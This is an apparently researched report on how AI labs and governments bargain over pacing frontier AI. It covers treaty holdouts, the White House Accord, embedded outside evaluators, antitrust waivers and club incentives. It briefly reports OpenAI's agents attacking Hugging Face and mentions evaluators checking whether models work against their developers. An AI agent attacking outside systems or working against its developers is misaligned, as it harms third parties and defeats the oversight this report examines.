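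The consensus rule made it easy for Pakistan to stop the talks, but changing the rule might not have achieved much. When India blocked the nuclear test-ban treaty at the same conference in 1996, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. The treaty has still not entered into force because it requires ratification by 44 named states, and several have not ratified it.

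India would probably also stay out of a fissile-material treaty without Pakistan, since it would not want to stop producing while Pakistan continued. China might then reconsider because of India. The United States, Britain, France and Russia have already announced that they stopped producing this material for weapons, so a treaty among those four would change little. Pakistan's refusal therefore matters under any voting rule. It may also suit other states that dislike the treaty, since they don't have to say so while Pakistan is blocking it.

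### The Paris declaration

The February 2025 AI summit in Paris ended with a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. Sixty-one countries and blocs signed it, including China, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to a France 24 report cited in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026).

No rule let the two absent governments block the others, and signing required so little that no signatory put itself at a disadvantage by going ahead without them. The six signatories of the White House Accord were in much the same position in 2026, when other AI companies stayed out.

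But if the declaration had contained strict limits on frontier models, other countries would have had little reason to accept them without the United States, because most of the leading labs are American and would not have been covered. It would also have been hard to satisfy both holdouts with one concession. Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A more detailed text might have satisfied Britain but increased American opposition.

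### The Senate's moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate planned to pass the bill through a procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. The later Senate version used participation linkage by requiring states to stop enforcing their AI laws if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund.

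Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, opposed the moratorium. Tennessee is home to Nashville's music industry, and in 2024 it passed a law to protect performers from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn announced a compromise. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on people's names, likenesses and voices, as long as those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics argued that companies could use that phrase to defeat the laws the compromise was supposed to save.

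Blackburn withdrew her support the next day, saying the language was not acceptable to the people who most needed protection. She then joined the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey in an amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 in the early hours of 1 July. Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against. The rest of the bill became law three days later.

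It is unclear whether Blackburn alone brought down the moratorium, although the sequence of events suggests she did. Republicans held 53 seats, and an amendment fails on a tie, so even with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus in favour, the amendment needed four Republicans. Blackburn's vote was therefore decisive only if exactly three other Republicans would have voted for the amendment whatever she did.

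The moratorium already faced opposition before she withdrew. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had promised to fight it, and Collins was ready to sponsor the amendment. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general from both parties had asked Congress to remove it. The House had passed the bill by a single vote and would have to vote again on the Senate's version. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene said she would have voted against the bill if she had known it contained the moratorium. Republican leaders could not easily risk the whole bill for this one provision.

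The final vote doesn't measure that earlier opposition. Once the moratorium was clearly going to lose, a senator gained nothing by defending it and risked angering voters at home, so even its author abandoned it. As in Granovetter's crowd, the last senators to turn against it may have had very different views from the first. Blackburn's withdrawal most likely turned existing opposition into a lopsided defeat. If the compromise had held, the moratorium might have narrowly survived in the Senate, but it would still have faced trouble in the House.

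A majority could remove the disputed AI provision from the bill, so the quarrel over it did not block the tax cuts. In Geneva, however, removing an issue from the programme required the consent of the states that insisted on it.

### When is a holdout decisive?

A holdout decides the outcome if the others would go ahead if it agreed but can't or won't otherwise. The first condition is easy to forget. Pakistan's consent would achieve little if another state then revealed its own objection, and a better offer to Blackburn might not have won over the House.

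How much damage a holdout can do depends on what the agreement requires as well as on the voting rule. A lab that could soon overtake the leaders can break up a pacing agreement without a formal veto, while one that is two years behind can do little damage until it begins to catch up. Neither has much power over an agreement to report incidents, which is useful even with only a few members.

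## What have labs and governments traded with each other?

In the second half of 2026, American AI companies and their government bargained over pacing with no pending treaty or bill that a holdout could block. They mostly exchanged public promises, and hardly any of these depended on another party's promise.

### An employee letter and an essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, emphasised that they wanted the option to slow down later and were not calling for an immediate slowdown. They reasoned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI's Leo Gao wrote that "no individual actor is willing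 to stop unilaterally" (quoted in Shivam, *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*).

The letter offered the government nothing in return and committed no company to anything. Its signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence lab, but they signed as individuals. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic publicly backed the letter, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

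John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge could give labs the confidence to hold back if they face a trust dilemma, but it would achieve little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each lab is better off racing whatever the others do.

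Amodei went further in the essay he published on 12 September. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. His plan has three steps:

| Step | Who acts | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Each frontier lab, starting with Anthropic | Nothing, in Anthropic's case |
| Set common safety standards and limits on pace | Frontier labs in democracies | The other labs, and legal help from governments |
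| Coordinate with authoritarian states | The United States and other democracies | China's cooperation, and ways to check it |

Amodei ranked possible global agreements by difficulty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still, and a general slowdown or pause would be the hardest.

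The second step also depends on China. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals, because beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. If the lead is nine months, the labs can slow down by up to nine months, or less if China catches up in the meantime. This helps explain why his November essay paired pacing with support for three export-control bills, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. In the worked example of states A and B, chips were exchanged for Chinese testing, whereas Amodei's plan withholds them to protect the lead that allows American labs to slow down.

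### Agreement in nine hours

The heads of rival labs responded the same day. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m. An hour later, Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed at 12.30, and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

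Only Altman added a specific promise, to match Anthropic on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Musk and Hassabis did not say what their own companies would do, so nobody could later accuse them of breaking a commitment.

The agreement also hid a dispute about who should be in charge. In an October interview with Politico, Altman said the world would have to accept some bad consequences in return for the technology's benefits. He rejected the idea that a single San Francisco lab should control the technology to avoid the risks, according to Infostart's *Manipuláció és megtévesztés* (2026).

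President Trump refused to go along and, in a social media post on 14 September, dismissed the alarm as the latest hoax, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. Infostart reports that he argued limits would handicap American companies against Chinese ones and that existing law enforcement was enough. Vice-President Vance suspected a Trojan horse for companies that would profit from new rules.

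David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

Failing to take up the dare would prove less than Sacks suggested. A lab that only wants to burden its rivals will wait, but so will a lab that sincerely wants everyone to slow down and expects to lose its business if it goes first. Going first is stronger evidence of sincerity because it requires a sacrifice that an insincere lab would rather not make. Anthropic's training delay in November is evidence of this kind, though the sacrifice was fairly small.

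Berkowitz, an American reporter, judged the day after the essay that nobody in China was having a similar moment. Within two weeks, Xi had agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel. But neither requires China to slow down, so nobody in China had taken up Amodei's third step.

### What "employee-like access" came to mean

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The pledge left a lot to negotiate. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic became more flexible during the talks and reached terms with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research,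 Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with office space and company hardware | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, to assess four specific claims |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

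Apollo also needs OpenAI to confirm anything it learns from talking to employees, unless Apollo can establish the point independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz sets out these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the programme doesn't fulfil Altman's September promise.

Safety researchers who spoke to NPR thought so too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships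 (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

Anthropic's version also has limits. METR has the highest of three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, has the lowest, in which evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

To help with pacing, an evaluator must be able to notice a lab speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can sustain a slower pace only if they learn of each other's progress soon enough. Apollo's four claims are about whether OpenAI's models work against their developers, so its team could assess them well without learning that a new training run had begun early. METR's work is more relevant to pace, since it will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An outside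 report on how far AI has sped up Anthropic's own model development has already prompted calls for regulation, so a lab that lets evaluators look at its pace takes a real political risk.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. It runs to about 300 words. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, in which each company commits itself to four layers of controls:

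1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks these controls and fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

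The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. But Stan (2026) notes in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump's AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign* that they set no penalties or timeline. Nothing in the four layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The outside auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, which even weak controls can do.

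Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Several other guests at the White House that day did not sign, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies therefore made no commitment under the accord, but they did not necessarily oppose it.

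The idea came from Zuckerberg. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that he sat next to House Speaker Mike Johnson at the state dinner for Xi on 24 September, and that the two discussed their concerns about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then spoke to Huang and circulated a draft, and Huang helped him gather support. Two of Politico's sources said administration officials also helped shape the text.

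Neither Zuckerberg nor Huang favoured coordinated pacing. Zuckerberg thinks each lab should set its own pace, and in an August call with Trump he had opposed an independent AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the non-profit that oversees American stockbrokers. Huang rejects calls for a pause. With pace left out, Amodei and Zuckerberg could sign the same document, which fits Sebenius's point that negotiators can create a deal by removing an issue. Both men later described the document as "a start".

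### What did each side get?

The companies gave little new. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside evaluators, and the accord's looser wording may have helped OpenAI. When OpenAI announced its four evaluators, it said the work supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, but that OpenAI looks like it is retreating from Altman's stronger pledge by not mentioning it.

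The government promised nothing in return, at least in writing. Trump had turned down new restrictions two weeks earlier, so if the companies signed to avoid them, he had already decided against them. Signing also didn't protect the companies from existing law. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

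The companies may have had more to gain from Congress. *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* (Gold, 2026) reported that legislators were begging Johnson in September to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and that industry leaders were bracing for a Democratic majority by early October. A signed accord lets a company tell Congress that it is already acting. But it also gives Congress a list of four measures that six companies have called critical to a safe future, which makes it harder for those companies to argue that a law requiring the measures would be unreasonable.

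Trump gained a way to respond to a series of alarming incidents without having to regulate anyone. Sacks credited the president's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said, "Self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

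### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the pledges?

Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it has no enforcement mechanism of its own. But American law forbids companies from deceiving their customers, and the FTC has long used that rule against companies that broke their published privacy policies. If a lab told customers that an independent auditor checked its models and no auditor did, the FTC could act whether or not the accord is a contract.

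The commission already takes a broad view of this power over AI. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) describes the commission's July proposal on the accuracy of AI models as a fairly aggressive theory of regulating them as potentially deceptive. Ferguson's investigation also covers deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to compel documents and testimony from executives.

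The accord's wording would make a case difficult, though. A promise of "robust" controls is hard to prove false. Because the accord sets no deadline, a company that has yet to appoint an auditor can say that it soon will. The FTC would also have to show that the statement was likely to mislead customers about something that mattered to them. It could more easily act against a specific false claim, such as a published statement that evaluators have seen a particular model when they haven't, but it probably couldn't punish a lab just for having poor safeguards.

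### Permission to slow down together

Amodei's second step could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact among rivals to delay better products looks a lot like a cartel's agreement to cut output. Amodei therefore wants the government to give labs a waiver.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration calls the request "moat-digging" because it thinks the companies want protection from new competitors. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC Chair Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption.

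Others in the industry doubt that labs need an antitrust exemption or should have one. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an exemption before working on safety. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules for such a consequential technology while shielded by an antitrust waiver. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

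Altman and Amodei can both be right, because the legal risk depends on what the labs do together. In rough terms, American law treats the possibilities like this:

| What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each slows down on its own | Very low |
| They share safety research or write testing standards | Usually low, if they keep commercial plans out of it |
| One announces a delay and others independently copy it | Low, unless the announcement amounts to an invitation to collude |
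| They agree on a maximum pace of development | High without an exemption |

Labs can reduce some of these risks without a new law. They can ask the Justice Department to state whether it would challenge a plan, and a 1984 statute limits damages against joint research ventures that notify the government. Neither route does much to reduce the risk for the arrangement in the last row, which is the one pacing most needs.

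An exemption could in principle be a good trade. Only the government can grant it, it requires no public money, and the labs would offer restraint in return. The Trump administration had no interest in obtaining restraint. A government that did want it would still have reason to worry that the labs might use the exemption to protect their prices or keep out a new rival. Until Congress acts, the law encourages the arrangement in the third row, in which labs watch and copy one another without agreeing on anything.

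### Federal safety rules in exchange for preemption

A different trade has been before Congress, in which AI companies' allies could accept federal safety requirements in exchange for preemption of state AI laws. Many AI companies dislike having to follow different laws in different states, and only Congress can reliably override those laws. Many supporters of state laws would prefer strong national rules if they could get them.

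After the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, the first attempts to revive it offered nothing in exchange. Supporters tried to put it into a defence spending bill and failed again. In December 2025, Trump issued Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed officials to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous, which revived the participation linkage in the Senate's version of the moratorium.

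The president could not deliver preemption alone. His order required the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that alter the truthful outputs of AI models. In Moriarty's view, the commission made no meaningful argument in its July 2026 proposal that federal law frees companies from state AI laws. So the bargaining returned to Congress, where the White House framework and the draft by Obernolte and Trahan were already circulating. In June, OpenAI's Altman had urged lawmakers to fund testing by the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement that the government approve a model before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026).

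To see why a deal is hard to find, imagine two groups of legislators, with invented payoffs. Federal safety rules are worth 4 to the safety group and −3 to the light-touch group. Complete preemption is worth −6 to the safety group and 5 to the light-touch group. If Congress preempts a share *z* of state AI law and these payoffs shrink in proportion, then:

- the safety group gains if 4 − 6*z* is above 0, so *z* must be below 0.67.
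- the light-touch group gains if 5*z* − 3 is above 0, so *z* must be above 0.60.

A deal exists, but negotiators could easily miss it. The range of *z* that benefits both groups also depends on what the states do. Suppose they pass stricter laws, so that complete preemption is worth 8 to the light-touch group and −8 to the safety group. Both groups then gain when *z* is between 0.375 and 0.5, so a deal is easier to find and leaves more state law in place. The 2025 order works in the opposite direction, because the safety group has less to trade if courts strike down state laws.

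Amodei's November essay takes a position close to *z* = 0. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants no change to tort liability, the duty to pay for harm caused by one's carelessness, so a company could not escape a lawsuit by showing that it had obeyed the federal rules. This rules out two of the concessions companies might most want in return for accepting regulation. In the example, the light-touch group would refuse these terms unless it feared that a later Congress would impose something worse.

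Sacks called the November proposals regulatory capture too, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some merit, because a large lab can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a small one. But a company that wanted to capture its regulators would probably also ask them to override stricter state laws and shield it from lawsuits, and Amodei opposes both.

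Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about frontier safety, but sees room for preemption on ordinary matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety. Splitting the trade by subject in this way could suit labs that mainly want uniform rules for everyday products, and would leave states free to deal with the most dangerous models. But child safety and the imitation of performers were the subjects that Cruz and Blackburn tried to protect in their 2025 compromise. The legislators who care most about these subjects would be giving up state rules on them in exchange for a concession on frontier safety, and they have already shown that they can stop a bill.

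By early December 2026, Congress had passed neither preemption nor safety requirements for frontier models. The election gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, so opponents of broad preemption have less reason to accept it now. Trump can still veto a bill that contains only safety rules, which gives both parties some reason to keep negotiating.

### The European code of practice

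The European Union has also relied on companies to volunteer, but it backs its request with a law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has placed duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. The code covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models.

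A company that signs the code gets an easier way to show that it obeys the law. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that it could consider their commitments when setting fines. It also promised to treat signatories that fell short in the first year as acting in good faith. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties, must find its own way to prove it meets them, and can expect more questions.

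Suppose proving compliance with the law would cost a company 6 on its own and 4 under the code, which also contains commitments beyond what the law requires. The company should sign if those extra commitments cost it less than 2. Without the law, it would have no compliance to prove, and signing would only add the cost of the extra commitments.

Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. In terms of the example, he was saying that the burden of the extra commitments was greater than 2. Meta's refusal did not break up the coalition. OpenAI and the French company Mistral had already said they would sign, and Anthropic and Google announced afterwards that they would too. These companies had little reason to follow Meta, since refusing did not exempt it from the law.

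Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest, especially the copyright provisions. It must show by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. If the Commission had insisted on all three chapters or none, as in Conconi and Perroni's tie-in, xAI might have accepted copyright terms it disliked, or might have rejected the safety chapter too.

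The Commission gained the power to fine companies under these rules on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives both signatories and non-signatories a reason to comply that no company has under the White House Accord. Easier compliance is valuable to companies only because they would face these duties anyway, so Europe could offer it in exchange for a signature while giving up almost nothing.

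### Matching a rival without a contract

Altman's promise on evaluators shows how quickly one lab can match another's commitment. Within three hours of Amodei's essay, OpenAI had publicly agreed to do the same, without negotiations, legislation or an antitrust waiver. OpenAI took another nine weeks to announce a programme, which was narrower than Anthropic's arrangement with METR. A contract would have required the two companies to define "employee-like access". Without one, OpenAI decided for itself what would count, and risked only criticism if it fell short.

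Small shortfalls can add up if labs keep matching each other. Suppose one lab delays a model by 10 weeks, and it and a rival then take turns matching 80 per cent of each other's last delay, perhaps because each thinks its own caution is worth more than the other's. The delays shrink from 10 weeks to 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1, and to about one week after ten rounds of matching, even though neither lab has refused to cooperate. A lab can stop the decline by sticking to 10 weeks whatever the other does, but then it can no longer use its delay to reward a careful rival or punish a careless one.

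It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's response was an attempt to match Anthropic. OpenAI had signed the accord in the meantime, its agents had caused the Hugging Face incident, and California sued it the same week it announced its evaluators. Any of these could have led it to bring in outsiders. Anthropic's example probably influenced what OpenAI promised, because Altman used Anthropic's terms within hours.

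An outside evaluator can supply some of the definitions that a contract would have included. METR works with both companies and can compare what each lets it see. Before Anthropic announced its terms, METR had proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. If the most respected evaluators refused to work on weaker terms, a lab would have to accept these terms to claim that it matched its rivals. But labs currently choose their own evaluators, so a lab that dislikes METR's terms can look for a less demanding one.

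## What can keep parties in and reduce a holdout's power?

Labs that only match one another can stop whenever they like, and so can the members of most voluntary pacts. In the ten-party example, where a party's restraint lowered its own payoff by 3.5 but added 1 to every party's payoff, including its own, a pact of four held together, but a member of any larger pact gained 2.5 by leaving.

A club benefit is something that members get and can deny to outsiders. If it is worth at least 2.5 to each member, nobody gains by leaving. With a benefit of 3, the numbers are:

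| Members | Member without the benefit | Member with the benefit | A member that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 6 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9.5 | 9 |

No member now wants to leave a pact larger than four, even one with all ten parties. Outsiders want to join, so the pact grows until everyone is in. A penalty of 3 on outsiders would change the decision in the same way, but it would make outsiders worse off instead of making members better off.

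The benefit has to be worth 2.5 after subtracting what members contribute to it. If ten labs each put 3 into a pot and took 3 out, none would have a new reason to stay.

### Shared research

Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed using the benefits of joint research to keep countries in an environmental agreement. In their model, the environmental agreement is profitable for every country but unstable, because each would rather benefit from the others' emissions cuts without making its own. Linking it to a profitable and stable research agreement stabilizes it, because a country that stops cutting its emissions also loses the research.

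Research can become a weaker reason to stay in a club as the club grows, because part of its value is the lead it gives members over outsiders. Suppose there are ten parties, and the benefit is worth 0.6 to each member for every party still outside. With five members, it is worth 3 to each, which is enough to keep them in. With six, it is worth only 2.4, so one would leave. If all ten joined, it would be worth nothing.

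AI labs want most research in order to beat each other, so shared research might lose much of its value to them when their rivals have it too. Safety research should lose less, since a technique for catching a misbehaving model is useful to a lab even if every rival has it. But safety research is a poor benefit to reserve for members, because they are safer when outsiders use it too and would hesitate to withhold it.

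### Penalties that grow with membership

A trade penalty can become stronger as a club grows, because more countries impose it. Suppose each member's penalty costs each outsider 0.6, and the penalties end if the pact does:

| Members | A member gets | A member that left would get | An outsider gets | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
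| 6 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 3.6 | – | – |

A pact of four can't grow one member at a time, because a single outsider would lose 0.1 by joining. But if two outsiders joined at the same time, each one's payoff would rise from 1.6 to 2.5, and the rest would then want to join too.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to penalize countries that stayed out. Its members agreed to stop trading the chemicals with nonmembers, and later to stop importing nonmembers' products that contained them. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions were an important reason. *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage* describes his broader proposal to link environmental protection to talks on freer trade, so that free riders would face trade sanctions.

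The treaty had other advantages too. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that helped developing countries switch to substitutes, and China and India joined the treaty soon afterwards. American officials had calculated that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if nobody else did. Trade restrictions probably helped complete a coalition whose most important members already wanted to act. Completing such a coalition is much easier than getting the United States and China to slow their AI development.

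### Nordhaus's climate club

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes a club whose members would each keep a minimum price on carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on a product's carbon content, because its purpose is to make countries join.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model with 15 regions. In one example, every other high-income country has joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a ton, and the United States is deciding whether to follow. The figures are billions of dollars a year:

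| | United States joins | United States stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | +10.7 | +7.3 |
| Total without a tariff | −1.2 | +7.0 |
| Effect of a 4 per cent tariff | +36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total with the tariff | +35.5 | −8.6 |

Without the tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion better off outside. With it, the country is $44.1 billion better off inside.

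In the model, no region joined without a tariff. A 3 per cent tariff captured all the potential gains at a carbon price of $25, and a 5 per cent tariff captured nearly all of them at $50. At $100, even a 10 per cent tariff did not bring everyone in. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than a $50 target because most countries preferred to pay the tariff. Similarly, a very strict limit on AI training with a weak penalty could produce less restraint than a milder limit would.

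Much of the American incentive in the table comes from tariffs the United States would charge countries still outside, and that income disappears as they join. With a 2 per cent tariff, Nordhaus estimates that the United States would gain $23 billion a year as the only member but lose only $10 billion as the only outsider. The incentive doesn't generally fade this way, since the same two figures summed over all 15 regions are $98 billion and $102 billion.

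Nordhaus's tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, since small tariffs improve their terms of trade. But penalties over AI would often also hurt the countries that impose them. A country that refuses to sell chips to outsiders loses the sales, and one that refuses to buy outsiders' AI services has to use worse ones.

### Retaliation and coercion

Nordhaus assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and wants countries to amend trade law to forbid it. Retaliation makes a big difference to a new club. If each outsider in the ten-party example also took 0.6 from each member, the members of a pact of four would get −3.1 each and do better with no pact at all. The pact would need eight members, instead of six, to be safe from exit. Nobody would be left to retaliate once everyone had joined, but the club might never get that far.

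A penalty can also force a party into a deal that harms it. Suppose restraint costs one of the ten parties 12 instead of 3.5. It would get −2 in a full pact and 0 with no pact. If the other nine each took 1.3 from it for staying out, it would get −2.7, so it would join and be worse off than with no pact. In Nordhaus's results, regions did worse than with no cooperation in 12 per cent of cases. The losers were mostly economies that emit a lot of carbon for what they produce, such as South Africa.

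Nordhaus defends the penalty on the grounds that a country outside the club harms everyone else. With a 2 per cent tariff, the United States would lose $10 billion by staying out, but its extra emissions would do $16 billion of damage to other countries. On this view, the penalty only makes an outsider bear some of the harm it causes. This defence would be harder to make for AI because governments disagree about how dangerous it is, and a government that thinks its labs are safe will see the penalty simply as a threat.

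### Requiring everyone to join

A minimum participation clause keeps an agreement from binding anyone until a stated number or set of parties has joined. If the clause requires all ten parties to join, each must choose between getting 6.5 and getting nothing, so it signs.

If one party refuses, the other nine could drop the clause and go ahead. They would get 5.5 each, and the party that refused would get 9. Their threat to abandon the deal is therefore hard to believe, but it can deter refusal without being certain. A party that sees a chance *r* of the others giving up expects 9(1 − *r*) from refusing, which is less than the 6.5 it would get by accepting once *r* is above 28 per cent. Making the deal harder to reopen will help, for example by requiring every parliament to ratify a new version.

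The threat is much more credible in a pacing agreement, because nine parties really would give up if the tenth could do them enough harm by racing. In that case, the clause adds nothing to the threat, but it reassures early signers that they won't have to slow down while a rival is still racing.

A strict clause also gives each required party a veto, as the nuclear test-ban treaty shows. The Montreal Protocol's clause was more flexible, requiring only 11 countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. An AI agreement could count computing power in the same way. If the United States had 70 per cent of the relevant chips, China 20 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent, a two-thirds rule would give a veto only to the United States. An 85 per cent rule would give vetoes only to the United States and China.

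### How people respond to these rules

People seem more willing to abandon an unfair deal than the theory assumes. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2009), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let people in groups of four set up a body that would make its members contribute to a shared fund. The body took effect only if everyone who had joined voted for it. Members often voted it down when someone had stayed out, even though they would have earned more by accepting. The bodies that did take effect mostly included all four people. A holdout facing such players would have good reason to take a minimum participation clause seriously. Governments, however, may be less willing than these players to give up a large gain out of resentment.

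Parties can also make their commitments conditional on each other's, on the principle of "I will if you will". In 2015, MacKay, Cramton, Ockenfels and Stoft argued for a climate agreement of this kind, with one negotiated carbon price for all countries. Schmidt and Ockenfels tested the principle in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021). Participants had different costs and benefits, and cooperated more when they negotiated one common commitment than when they made individual pledges or tailored a commitment to each person.

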